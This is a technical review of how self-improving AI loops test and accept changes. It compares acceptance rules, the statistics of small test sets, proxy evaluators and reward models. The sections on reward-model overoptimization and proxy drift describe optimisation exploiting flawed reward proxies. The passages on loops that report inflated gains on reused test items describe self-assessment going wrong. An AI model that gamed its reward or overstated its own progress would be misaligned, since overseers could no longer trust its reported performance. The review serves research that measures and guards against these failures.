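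A choice was acceptable if the agent was within the buyer's price limit and its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the best affordable agent. This standard is lenient with only 48 tasks. Two agents must differ by at least 12.5 points before the usual exact test can separate them, and the true gap must be about 21 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. On another benchmark, no two agents were distinguishable, so any affordable choice counted as a success.

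With a quarter of the full budget, successive halving picked the most accurate affordable agent 60.5% of the time, but its picks averaged only 1.4 points below the best. As best-arm theory suggests, agents with nearly equal accuracy are hard to tell apart, and picking the wrong one loses little accuracy.

The 6.55% figure is also relative to exhaustive testing, which few buyers would do. Testing all the agents on randomly chosen tasks reached the same standard for $755.98, and successive halving cost roughly half that. The main replay also assumed that the buyer knew the cost of each test in advance. Successive halving was cheapest or tied for cheapest on all seven benchmarks under that assumption, but cheapest on four when the assumption was removed and the standard was slightly stricter. More elaborate methods gave no consistent advantage.

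On the software-repair tasks, a stopping rule ended testing when no agent's estimated accuracy seemed likely to improve much. This saved 16% of the evaluation budget but lowered the share of acceptable choices from 76% to 61%.

### How far the savings generalise

The reported savings over exhaustive testing range from about half to more than nine tenths. They are much smaller, though usually still positive, when the comparison is with simple alternatives such as testing random subsets of items or rotating among runs.

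The tasks are also a narrow sample. Circle packing appears in the studies of EvoAlloc, BaSE and *Evolution or Illusion?*, but checking a packing takes almost no resources, so it is only a stand-in for evaluations that take many. Most settings had three to ten runs. None of the studies of language-model loops used a physical experiment or a live trial.

If tests were expensive, the resources used by the allocator would hardly matter, since a language model could study a candidate for an hour and still use little compared with a four-day battery test. But the allocator would have much less data to learn from. EvoAlloc considers a new strategy after every ten full evaluations, and EvalAlloc uses ten before it begins to save any. A laboratory with a budget of 30 tests would have used a third of it by then. Methods that start with reasonable assumptions, such as reservation values based on experts'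 estimates, look better suited to such budgets, although these studies did not test them on budgets this small.

A user can't simply copy the best settings from a published study. Oved and colleagues found the best split between runs and iterations only after completing all 8,000 proposals for a method and task, and they regard predicting it in advance as an open problem. For now, a user can hedge by starting several runs, testing all candidates on the same items, and keeping part of the budget to retest the finalists.

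## When to keep a change, over many rounds

In a loop, a mistaken acceptance affects everything later built on it. Most loops score every round's candidates on the same test items, because new items take money or labour to produce. The *acceptance rule*, which decides whether a tested candidate replaces the incumbent, must account for both problems.

### What repetition adds

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, give three reasons why loops accept changes that don't help. Two of them are the winner's curse and repeated testing, since each round is another chance for a useless change to pass by luck. If a rule accepts a useless candidate 5% of the time, it has a 64% chance of accepting at least one in 20 rounds.

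The third reason applies only when the loop reuses its test items. The generator builds on changes that scored well on those items, so later candidates can fit the items rather than the task. Standard corrections for repeated testing don't cover this, because they assume the test items played no part in producing the candidates.

### The main acceptance rules

*Greedy acceptance* keeps the best candidate whenever it scores higher than the current version. A *fixed significance test* keeps it only if chance alone would rarely produce so large a lead. For pass-or-fail items, the usual choice is McNemar's test, which ignores items where both versions get the same result and checks whether the candidate passes more of the remaining items than a 50/50 chance would explain.

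*Select-then-confirm* picks the best candidate on half of the items and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. If the loop reuses the second half every round, the accept-or-reject decisions based on it gradually shape the search too. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter separation. An agent can write its own tests for debugging, but an outside audit determines which changes are accepted, and the agent never sees the audit's tasks or scores.

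A *Bayes threshold* accepts a candidate only if its expected true gain is positive after shrinking the measured gain toward the average for candidates. If μ is the average candidate's true effect relative to the incumbent, *s* the spread of true effects and *e* the noise in a measured gain, the measured gain must exceed −μe²/s². Greedy acceptance is therefore the best rule for a single round only if the average candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent.

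The table shows the lead each rule requires in the earlier example, where *s* is 2 points, the noise variance is 0.1 per item and the average candidate is 3 points worse than the incumbent. The calculations assume the incumbent's score is exact.

| Items per candidate | Greedy | 5% significance test | Bayes threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | above 0 | 13.0 points | 47 points |
| 64 | above 0 | 6.5 points | 11.7 points |
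| 256 | above 0 | 3.3 points | 2.9 points |
| 1,024 | above 0 | 1.6 points | 0.7 points |

The significance test is too lenient with few items and too strict with many, because it does not use μ or *s*. The Bayes threshold uses both, and estimating them usually requires a pilot run with a large test set.

### Tests that allow constant checking

A tester who checks an ordinary significance test after every item, and stops at the first significant result, will get false alarms far more than 5% of the time. An *anytime-valid* test keeps its error rate no matter how often the tester checks. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) applies such a test, in the form of a betting game, to improvement loops.

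1. Start with a wealth of 1, and run the candidate and the incumbent on the same item. If they get the same result, go to the next item.
2. Otherwise, bet half the current wealth on the candidate. Wealth grows by half if the candidate succeeded where the incumbent failed, and falls by half in the opposite case.
3. Accept the candidate as soon as wealth reaches 20. Reject it if the items run out first.

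If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each bet is at best fair, so average wealth never rises above 1. The chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20. Eight wins in a row are enough to reach 20, so a strong candidate can finish early and save evaluations.

The test is hard to pass on a small test set because a candidate has to be at least eight items ahead, which is half of a 16-item set. The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so a run that tests 100 useless candidates could accept about five of them. Shawn makes no theoretical claim about the effects of reusing items across rounds.

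### Which rule did best over whole runs

Hu and Tang compared acceptance rules, with hypotheses fixed in advance. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters rewrote their own instructions for three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving arithmetic word problems (GSM8K). Each loop started from a one-sentence instruction and produced four rewrites a round for 20 rounds. It scored the rewrites on a fixed selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items, and Hu and Tang measured true accuracy on another 600.

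The smaller model worked on all three tasks and the larger one only on TREC, with eight runs for each rule in each of these four settings. The table shows the final gain on the 600 held-out items, averaged over the four settings, and the number of accepted changes that lowered held-out accuracy.

| Rule | Gain, 16 items | Gain, 64 items | Harmful, 16 items | Harmful, 64 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
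| Greedy | 7.2 points | 9.3 points | 19 of 69 | 34 of 111 |
| Significance test | 2.0 points | 7.7 points | 0 of 3 | 5 of 28 |
| Select-then-confirm | 5.6 points | 8.6 points | 5 of 31 | 16 of 60 |
| Bayes threshold from a pilot | 5.0 points | 8.1 points | 15 of 50 | 25 of 82 |

None of the alternatives beat greedy acceptance on average. With 16 items, the Bayes rule finished 2.1 points behind greedy acceptance (95% confidence interval: 4.3 behind to 0.1 ahead). The significance test avoided harmful changes by accepting almost no changes. As a result, it lost 7 points with the smaller model and 12 with the larger on TREC, where large real gains were available.

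A bigger selection set helped more than any change of rule, but only on TREC. Going from 16 to 256 items there raised the greedy loops' gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points with the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 with the larger. On GSM8K the increase was too small to distinguish from chance, and on Banking77 no rule gained more than half a point at any size. The 256-item set takes 16 times as many evaluations.

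The stricter rules did work on single decisions. Hu and Tang replayed individual rounds, drawing 16 new items for each decision. On average, greedy acceptance lowered accuracy by 0.47 points per decision, while the Bayes rule raised it by 0.28, the significance test by 0.06 and PACE by 0.02. The Bayes rule accepted a candidate in only 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for greedy acceptance. With 128 new items, greedy acceptance gained 0.50 points per decision and the Bayes rule 0.66, which narrowed the gap between them from 0.75 points to 0.16.

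### How a lucky incumbent blocks later candidates

Reusing the test items may explain why greedy acceptance did better over whole runs than on single decisions. Suppose the incumbent's true accuracy is 60%, but it got 12 of the loop's 16 items right, or 75%. A new candidate then needs at least 13 correct answers, or 81%, to be accepted. One with a true accuracy of 65% would usually be rejected, even though it is better. Greedy acceptance therefore behaves like a much stricter rule, although no one set a threshold. Hu and Tang call this *lock-in*.

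Lock-in stops useful candidates as well as harmful ones, but in these loops most rewrites after the first were harmful. Inflated scores can also make an incumbent hard to replace. In rounds 11 to 20 of the greedy loops, incumbents' scores were inflated by an average of 13.6 points with 16 selection items, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256, after subtracting each selection set's error on the starting instruction.

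For 16 items, Hu and Tang's model of a decision on new items predicted that changes accepted in the first round would be overstated by an average of 9.0 points, and the observed average was 9.1. For changes accepted against an already selected incumbent, the model predicted 9.7 points, but the observed figure was 5.2. Lock-in would produce this pattern, because part of each later candidate's luck only offsets the luck in the incumbent's score.

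A more direct test replaced the 64 selection items every round. Over three runs, the greedy loops accepted 33 changes, compared with 16 with fixed items, and the share that were harmful rose from 25% to 39%. The final gain fell from 21.3 points to 14.4. This result is only suggestive, because the test covered one setting with few runs, and the loops with new items happened to have fewer valid candidates per round.

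Theory about evolutionary algorithms supports the same conclusion. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) proves that simple search methods tolerate much more noise if they never re-evaluate the parent. A second evaluation can make the parent look worse than it is and let a worse offspring replace it. Near the optimum, worse offspring are easy to generate, so this mistake happens often.

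The harm from lock-in depends on how many good candidates it blocks. In Hu and Tang's closely monitored runs, 16% of candidates in rounds 11 to 20 had a positive measured effect on the held-out items, but only 1.7% beat the incumbent on the selection set. Most of the others had effects within measurement error of zero, so the loops may have missed very little. But Zeng and colleagues' SkillOpt-Lite runs improved when more thorough testing made lucky incumbents rarer.

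### What a loop reports about its own progress

The greedy loops' final scores on the selection set exceeded their held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Reported gains were no more reliable with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, which Hu and Tang started from an already competent instruction. Over eight runs with 16 items, the reported gains averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0.

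GEPA, the published prompt optimiser, also overstated its gains when the validation set was small. With 16 validation items, its validation score on TREC rose by 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. With 256 items, the score rose by 15.9 points and the real gain was 18.9. The real gains were almost equal because both versions had the same total of 1,000 evaluations, so the one with the smaller set could search much more widely. A small validation set can therefore be reasonable for search even if it measures progress poorly.

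An *audit* on items the loop never uses for selection measures the gain better. Hu and Tang scored each loop's first and latest instructions on 64 such items. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a loop with 16 selection items uses on its candidates. The audit removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. True gains averaged only 6.2 points, so a single audit of this size is still imprecise.

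### The evidence for PACE

Shawn's results favour a stricter rule. The loops edited instructions for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, selecting changes on 40 items and auditing them on a separate 120. In one experiment, the starting instruction included a sentence planted to hurt performance, so removing it was a large known improvement. In five runs on GSM8K, greedy acceptance kept about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% didn't help, while PACE kept only the removal of the planted sentence.

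The final accuracies differed less. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 57 points under both rules. The 3-billion model gained 74 points with PACE and 54 with greedy acceptance, but the greedy results varied so much that Shawn treats the difference as better reliability rather than a higher average. When the planted gain was only 18 points, greedy acceptance captured all of it and PACE captured 14. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of items did as well as PACE on the large gains, so the benefit came mainly from requiring strong evidence. PACE used about 18% fewer evaluations than greedy acceptance.

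In the other experiment, the models' answers varied randomly and no large improvement was available. Greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them didn't help. The smallest model lost 4.9 points under greedy acceptance, while PACE accepted almost nothing and stayed at its starting accuracy. A rule that rejected every candidate would have done equally well here, so the experiment tests only whether a rule avoids false gains. Shawn also counts changes with no measured effect as false acceptances, so the largest model could have 100% false acceptances and lose no accuracy.

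The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their results.

- **Available gains.** On TREC, Hu and Tang's loops could improve a great deal over several rounds, so a strict rule gave up real gains. Shawn's loops had either one very large improvement or none worth finding.
- **Re-testing the incumbent.** Hu and Tang's loops scored each instruction once and stored the result, which lets lock-in build up. PACE runs both versions again for every comparison, and Shawn's greedy loops apparently did too. If they had kept old scores and all candidates were equally good, the incumbent would have changed only about four times in 100 rounds.
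- **Candidates per round.** Shawn's generator proposed one change per round, while Hu and Tang's loops picked the best of four.
- **Measure of success.** Shawn emphasises the number of false acceptances, and Hu and Tang emphasise final held-out accuracy.

Hu and Tang's main study didn't test PACE over whole runs, so it doesn't refute PACE. In earlier exploratory runs, they tried a similar betting test that set its bets differently. With 16 items, it accepted no changes. With 64 items on TREC, it gained an average of 16.0 points over three runs with the smaller model and 5.9 with the larger, compared with 17.8 and 15.4 for greedy acceptance.

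A threshold can help most when most candidates are harmful and the loop draws new test items every round, or re-tests an incumbent whose score varies, because lock-in then gives little protection. When the loop reuses a small test set and stores scores, lock-in already makes the incumbent hard to replace, and a threshold adds to that difficulty.

### A guarantee for the whole run

Sun and colleagues designed a rule called REUSE that limits the chance of any false acceptance in an entire run, even though the loop reuses its test items. After each round, the generator receives only the rule's decision (which candidate it accepted, if any) and no scores. The test items can therefore influence later candidates only through this short record of decisions. If the loop tests *K* candidates per round and has accepted *p* changes in the *t* − 1 rounds so far, there are C(*t* − 1, *p*)·*K*^*p* possible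 records, where C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose the *p* rounds with an acceptance.

REUSE divides the allowed error α among all these possibilities. Each comparison in round *t* gets

δ = α / [*t*(*t* + 1)(*p* + 1)(*p* + 2)·C(*t* − 1, *p*)·*K*^(*p*+1)].

The smallest improvement the rule can reliably accept is about √(2*d*·ln(2/δ)/*n*), where *n* is the number of items and *d* is the share of items on which the two versions get different results. With 2,000 items, 8 candidates per round, α of 5% and *d* of 20%, this minimum is 3.8 points in the first round. It rises to 9.7 points by round 100, after five acceptances. Sun and colleagues prove that a comparable increase is unavoidable for a class of threshold rules.

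REUSE was tested on loops that improved a program for classifying forest cover, with 200 rounds per run and either 2,000 or 10,000 reused test items. Across 30 runs at each size, none of its acceptances were false, compared with up to 20.7% for other methods. Its final accuracy was within 0.04 points of the best alternatives. As in Hu and Tang's study, avoiding false acceptances didn't produce a better final system, perhaps because test sets this large let through only very small mistakes. The guarantee could still be valuable where each accepted change is hard to reverse.

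### Why the last improvements take the most testing

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study what happens as an agent approaches perfect performance. Let *u* be the remaining gap, so an agent with an average reward of 0.98 out of 1 has a *u* of 0.02. Their theorem compares two candidates, one that closes half the gap and one that widens it by half. It makes these assumptions:

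- Every run earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the mix of tasks stays the same.
- A detector flags a fixed share *Z* of the current agent's runs as failures, and *u* is at most half of *Z*.
- The two candidates differ only on the flagged tasks.
- The test accepts a candidate that doesn't improve performance at most one time in eight, and accepts the better candidate at least half the time.

When the candidate is the harmful one, any test that meets these conditions needs at least *Z*/(10*u*) runs of it on average, whatever its rules for choosing tasks and stopping. With *Z* at 0.2 and *u* at 0.02, the bound is a single run, which is useless for planning a budget. The bound's growth matters more, since halving the gap doubles it. It grows because both candidates nearly always succeed, and only their rare failures tell them apart.

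The bound's growth also depends on the assumption that *Z* stays fixed. If the flagged share shrank in proportion to the gap, the bound would stop growing, because a tester could concentrate on the few tasks that still cause trouble. A loop that draws its tasks at random can't do this, so the number of runs it needs would still grow as 1/*u*.

Cai and colleagues' validation procedure needs far more runs. They show that about 1/*u*² runs per task, 1/*u*² failed tasks and 1/*u*² stored records are enough for the theorem's improving candidate. Because the procedure runs each task repeatedly, the total number of runs can grow as fast as 1/*u*⁴. Much of the difference comes from using error bounds that ignore how little the results vary near perfection. Cai and colleagues note that if the bound accounts for this low variance, about 1/*u* runs are enough to separate the two candidates on the flagged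 tasks.

The earlier resolution formula gives more practical numbers. Detecting that a candidate has halved the failure rate from 10% to 5% takes about 430 test items for each version, if the two versions' results are independent. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700. The gap is ten times smaller, which alone would require 100 times as many items, but the noise variance is also about ten times smaller, so the increase is only roughly tenfold.

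Each halving of the failure rate therefore takes about twice as much testing as the one before. A loop with a budget of 10,000 item-evaluations could confirm three halvings, from 10% to 1.25%, if every candidate it tested succeeded. If only one candidate in ten succeeded, the budget would cover only the first halving. The loop could continue with weaker evidence, as greedy loops do, but it would be less clear whether it was still improving.

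Some validation rules stop accepting changes even earlier. One of Cai and colleagues' rules allows a candidate to change performance on previously successful tasks by up to a set amount, and treats the whole change as a possible loss. If that amount is 5 points and the agent fails 10% of the time, the rule can't accept any candidate once average reward reaches 95.5%, even with unlimited testing. Their alternative uses each candidate's measured losses, which removes this limit but still requires precise measurements.

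An experiment on data-science programming tasks shows that a small validation set can miss useful changes. Cai and colleagues had an agent generate 288 changes to its harness. In repeated tests on separate tasks, an estimated 26% to 39% of the changes met their target, depending on how the agent had generated them. Only two passed validation, which used 48 tasks. Many of the apparent successes could have been noise, but further runs confirmed that one rejected change improved performance by at least 5.6 points on the separate tasks. Its estimated benefit at validation had been well above the target, but 48 tasks were too few to rule out a benefit below the target.

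## Cheap stand-ins for the real evaluation

A *proxy evaluator* is a stand-in for the real evaluation that uses fewer resources but is less accurate. It may be a coarse simulation, a statistical model of past results, a language model's assessment, or the first few minutes of a test that lasts for days. Loops mostly use proxies for *screening*, which means scoring many candidates with the proxy and sending only the best to the real evaluation.

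### What screening gains

Let ρ be the correlation between proxy scores and true quality across the generator's candidates. If scores and quality are jointly normal, the plant breeders' formula applies, with ρ as the accuracy. The candidate with the highest proxy score out of *K* then has an expected true quality ρ·*s*·κ_K above the pool's average, where *s* is again the standard deviation of true quality.

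When ρ is 0.5 and there are 100 candidates, this is about 1.25*s*. Without a proxy, a loop would need to evaluate about six candidates exactly to do as well. In the earlier example, a proxy with a ρ of 0.5 ranks candidates about as well as an 83-item test.

Screening helps more when the loop uses the real evaluation to make the final choice. If the loop runs an exact evaluation on the proxy's top 10 of 100 candidates and keeps the best, the expected advantage is about 2.2*s*. Without screening, the loop would need nearly 50 real evaluations to match that.

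Making the proxy more accurate usually improves the top choice more than scoring more candidates does. Scoring 10,000 candidates instead of 100 raises the top choice's advantage from 1.25*s* to 1.93*s*. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.77 would give the same advantage with 100 candidates.

### How search finds a proxy's mistakes

The formula holds ρ fixed, so a higher proxy score always means higher expected quality, and stricter screening never does harm. In a loop, ρ can change because the candidates with the highest proxy scores become the parents of later ones. The search then drifts toward candidates whose proxy scores overstate their quality, often in regions where nobody has checked the proxy.

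Liu and colleagues demonstrate this with published measurements of green fluorescent protein, which glows under certain light. They trained a proxy on variants close to the natural protein, then used it to search more distant ones. As the search moved away from the training examples, the proxy's scores rose to about 5.6, while measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

Here, the candidates got worse as their scores rose. This is worse than the winner's curse, which still leaves the top scorer better than average.

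### Reward models, the earlier case

Developers of language models met the same problem when they began training with *reward models*, which are networks fitted to people's choices between pairs of responses. Measuring the damage directly would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised responses against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

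One way to optimise is *best-of-n* sampling, which generates *n* responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. This is screening with *n* candidates. To measure how far the output has moved from the original model's, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, which for best-of-n is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* = √*D*, the gold score followed

gold score = *d*·(α − β*d*),

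where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The score rises until *d* reaches α/(2β), then falls, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone.

For *n* from 100 to 60,000, *d* is about three quarters of κ_n, so the first term, α*d*, is almost the same as the screening formula. The second term is the loss from pushing the proxy beyond the responses it was fitted to. Gao and colleagues chose the equation using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which retrains the language model to score well, gave a similar rise and fall with a slightly different equation.

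Bigger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons changed nothing.

Collecting fresh labels during the search should also help. If a reinforcement-learning run covers the same total distance in *k* rounds, with a new proxy for each, the equation implies a final score higher by β*d*·ln *k*. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. New labels would reduce the loss from drift, but not the ordinary noise reflected in α.

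*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the equation for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences. Overoptimization therefore occurs even without a separate reward model as an explicit proxy.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much gain a given amount of preference data can support. Suppose the data contain *M* comparisons, and a share *p* of the responses in them is relevant to a particular prompt. The comparisons cover at most 2*M* responses, and the data contain no information about the quality of any others. The gain is therefore limited to roughly what comes from picking the best of 2*pM* responses. For normally distributed quality, they prove that

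gain ≤ *s*·√(2·min{*D*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}).

If *D* is the smaller term, the loop could gain by searching harder. If the other term is smaller, further search can't raise the limit, so the loop needs more labels.

They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied *M* from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gain closely followed √ln *M*, although ln *M* fitted almost as well. Returns diminish quickly under either fit. If the gain is proportional to √ln *M*, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 40%.

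Both studies used a model as the gold standard, so their results measure how far a proxy departs from the model that supplied its labels. They exclude any errors in the human judgements that a real system would use.

### Janus, a proxy that changes with the search

If the search moves away from the data the proxy was based on, one remedy is to keep updating the proxy. But expensive tests produce few results to learn from, and most of those come from areas the search has already explored. In the Janus system, which Liu and colleagues built on the design of AlphaEvolve, a language model writes proxies as well as candidates.

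1. **Writing a proxy.** The language model reads a description of the task and the real test, then writes a short program that predicts a candidate's score. The program can use equations and conditions from the model's knowledge of the field.
2. **Calibration.** Janus fits the program's adjustable numbers to an archive of real results. The archive includes the best candidates, recent ones, ones close to breaking a constraint, and ones with unusual code.
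3. **Choosing proxies.** Janus ranks proxies mainly by whether their top few choices include the archive's best candidates. Accuracy on mediocre candidates matters little for screening.
4. **Regional credit.** Janus groups candidates with similar code into regions. In each region, a proxy gains credit when a candidate it recommended turns out to be an improvement, and loses credit when one fails. The proxies with the most credit in a region jointly score new candidates there.
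5. **Choosing what to test.** Candidates wait in a pool. Janus tests those with the best combination of predicted quality, uncertainty and novelty, and periodically tests one that no proxy has ranked, in case all the proxies share a mistake.
6. **Real validation.** A candidate can become a parent or replace the incumbent only after a real evaluation. Janus then discards its proxy score.

The last step limits the damage from a bad proxy, which can waste real evaluations but can't make a poor candidate the incumbent.

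A side experiment suggests why written programs can help. Several kinds of proxy used 12 simulations of a computer network to predict how many simultaneous senders would cause congestion in eight new settings. In the series of sender counts tried in the simulations, the language model's program missed the right count by an average of 0.5 positions, compared with 2.1 for the best conventional statistical model. The program could build on knowledge of how networks overload, while the statistical models had to infer a sudden change from 12 results.

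Liu and colleagues compared Janus with the same kind of search without proxies. The table shows how many real evaluations each needed to reach 99% of the improvement that the search without proxies eventually achieved.

| Task | Without proxies | Janus | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-charging a battery | 82 | 32 | 61% |
| Managing queues in a network | 222 | 100 | 55% |
| Separating two wavelengths of light | 48 | 40 | 17% |
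| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 | 80% |
| Restocking perishable goods | 29 | 5 | 83% |

The saving averages 59.1% across the five tasks. The two largest percentages come from searches that were already short, so the saving for all five tasks combined is lower, at 55%. Janus also had the higher average final score on every task, with three runs per method.

A Gaussian process proxy that scored candidates by the similarity of their code did worse than no proxy on four of the five tasks. Liu and colleagues also removed parts of Janus on two tasks, which worsened the results on both. When they stopped the proxies from evolving, the final improvement fell by 13% on the network task and 34% on the optical one.

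They also checked the proxies on 40 later candidates in each of three tasks, scoring how well each proxy ranked the top three, where 1 is perfect. Evolution raised the score from 0.69 to 0.97 for batteries, from 0 to 0.69 for networks and from 0.61 to 0.92 for optics.

Janus used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many language-model tokens per real evaluation as the search without proxies, but never more than about 26,000, which is negligible beside a test that takes hours. The quality of the language model mattered more. With a weaker model on the battery task, Janus trailed the search without proxies on average over the run, although it finished ahead.

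All five "real" evaluations were simulations. The battery task simulated 30 charging cycles at each of three temperatures, whereas the physical test described earlier takes about four days. The results therefore show that Janus can reduce calls to a fixed simulator. In a laboratory, the real test would also be noisy, so a proxy could gain or lose credit by chance.

### Short and coarse versions of the real test

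A proxy can also be a reduced version of the real evaluation, such as a shorter training run or a less detailed simulation. *Multi-fidelity search* combines these with full tests, choosing which candidate to test and how closely each test should match the real evaluation. Successive halving is a simple form of it.

Whether short tests are worthwhile depends on ρ and on how much of the budget they use. Suppose a short test uses a twentieth as much as a full one, full tests are exact, and the budget covers 20 full tests. Spending it all on full tests gives an expected advantage of 1.87*s*. The loop could instead spend half on short tests of 200 candidates and half on full tests of the ten that score best. If ρ is 0.5, the expected advantage rises to about 2.4*s*. If ρ is zero, the ten finalists are a random draw, and the expected advantage falls to 1.54*s*. The two plans break even when ρ is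 just under 0.2.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) recommends a two-step test, called a cascade, for evolving agents. The cascade tests every agent on a small set of questions and retests the top 20% on a larger one. This costs an estimated half as much as using the larger set for every agent. The cascade in Luo and colleagues' comparison retested the top quarter of agents and nearly matched full testing.

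Engineering designs often have several objectives and constraints, some of which take longer to measure than others. A car part, for instance, may need a quick weight calculation and a slow crash simulation. A planner has to decide which properties of each candidate to measure and which to predict with a statistical model. In *LLM-Based Evaluation Planning for Heterogeneous Optimization*, Ran, Brulin and colleagues (2026) gave this decision to a language model.

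The REP-HO system shows the model ten candidates at a time, with the predictions, their uncertainties, the cost of each measurement and the remaining budget. The full version also shows it a few earlier results from similar designs. The model then returns a list of measurements to make. The main comparison was with MFE-NSGA-III, which makes the same decision with a hand-designed formula. The table shows each method's average rank on standard test problems, where lower is better. Most comparisons included five methods, and the cost-imbalance results used 20 runs per setting.

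| What varied | Hand-designed formula | REP-HO with Qwen | REP-HO with DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalance in costs | 2.19 | 2.13 | 1.96 |
| Difficulty of constraints | 2.38 | 2.00 | 2.06 |
| Accuracy of the cheap predictions | 2.19 | 1.75 | 2.13 |
| Budget | 2.64 | 2.17 | 1.89 |
| Conflict between objectives | 2.06 | 2.71 | 1.96 |

The DeepSeek version ranked ahead of the formula in all five rows, and its model calls cost less than 11 cents per run. Several of the leads are tiny, and ranks don't show how much better the designs were. When the stand-in predictions were poor, the formula found better designs on one problem and REP-HO found better designs on the other, with large variation between runs on both.

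Planning the measurements does seem to matter. In a separate test, choosing the same number of measurements at random ranked worse on average (3.25) than using either of the two language models (2.25 and 2.42). With a small budget, REP-HO also used a larger share of its early measurements on constraints, which avoids wasting later ones on designs that can't work. The advantage of a language model here is mostly convenience, since it did about as well as a specialist's formula without anyone having to design one.

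### When one epoch predicts twenty

Searches over training recipes commonly train each candidate briefly and rank the results. Shrestha, Timofte and Ignatov (2026), in *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search*, checked this practice for programs that crop, recolour or otherwise alter training images. They scored every program by training an image classifier for one epoch (a single pass through the data), then retrained the ten best programs from each search method for 20 epochs. The table shows the rank correlation between the one-epoch and 20-epoch results, for 41 to 43 programs per row.

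| Images and network | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), ResNet | 0.76 | 0.58 to 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object), MobileNetV2 | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | −0.02 | −0.32 to 0.28 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object), ResNet | 0.02 | −0.28 to 0.33 |

One epoch is a twentieth of the full training, as in the example above, where short tests needed a ρ of almost 0.2 to be worthwhile. By that standard, one-epoch screening would clearly help on SVHN and would probably do more harm than good in the last two rows. The one-epoch scores alone are not enough to tell which case applies.

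Most of these programs had already been selected for high one-epoch scores, which can hide a correlation that exists in the full pool. Shrestha and colleagues therefore compared one-epoch scores from two different networks over the same range of scores. These still correlated at 0.82, so the narrow range alone probably doesn't explain the near-zero results. But two one-epoch scores correlate more easily than a one-epoch score and the real evaluation. One-epoch scores could still be useful for rejecting terrible programs.

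A plausible reason for the failures is that random changes to the images make early learning harder but can help a network generalise later. On CIFAR-10, a standard method called TrivialAugment reached 47% accuracy after one epoch, compared with 58% for unaltered images, so a one-epoch test would have rejected it. After 20 epochs it was ahead, by 80% to 77%.

The study also compared a large search with a small one. On CIFAR-10, a brute-force search scored 6,000 combinations of standard image operations. Its best one-epoch score was 61%, the highest of any method, but its best retrained program reached only 81% after 20 epochs. A language model that wrote ten programs had a best one-epoch score of 47% and a best final accuracy of 87%.

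Shrestha and colleagues suggest that picking the top few of 6,000 programs selects those that the proxy most overrates. This fits the theory, but the language model also wrote programs that the brute-force search could not have produced, which could also explain the result. The team acknowledges that it did not retrain a random sample of the 6,000, which would have separated the two explanations. If the brute-force finalists were worse than random, the proxy must have been misleading, because an uncorrelated proxy would have picked programs as good as a random draw.

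A poor proxy can also misdirect the generator's training. When Shrestha and colleagues trained two language models to write programs with higher one-epoch scores, those scores rose on all three image datasets. Average accuracy after 20 epochs rose for both models on SVHN, where the proxy was good, but for neither on CIFAR-100, where it was useless.

Lengthening the short test may make it more reliable. Accuracy after ten epochs correlated at 0.84 to 0.92 with accuracy after 20. These correlations are optimistic because both measurements come from the same training run, and a ten-epoch test saves only half the training. Using a smaller network looks safer than shortening the training, since programs ranked similarly on the small and large networks, both after one epoch and after 20.

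### Improvement without task evaluation

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) goes further and describes a method, ELITE, that removes task scores from the loop. A coding agent is a program, so a language model can read a proposed change and judge whether it makes sense. ELITE keeps the language model fixed and improves the agent's code.

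1. The language model reads the agent's code and a short history of earlier changes, then proposes seven improvements, each aimed at a specific weakness.
2. It implements each improvement separately, starting from the same parent agent.
3. Automatic checks reject versions that don't compile, can't load their tools or change files they shouldn't.
4. The language model compares the surviving versions, looking for changes that complement, duplicate or conflict with one another. It then writes a single new agent that combines the compatible ones.
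5. The new agent must pass further checks, including brief trial runs that test whether it calls tools correctly and stops when it should. If it fails, the parent stays.

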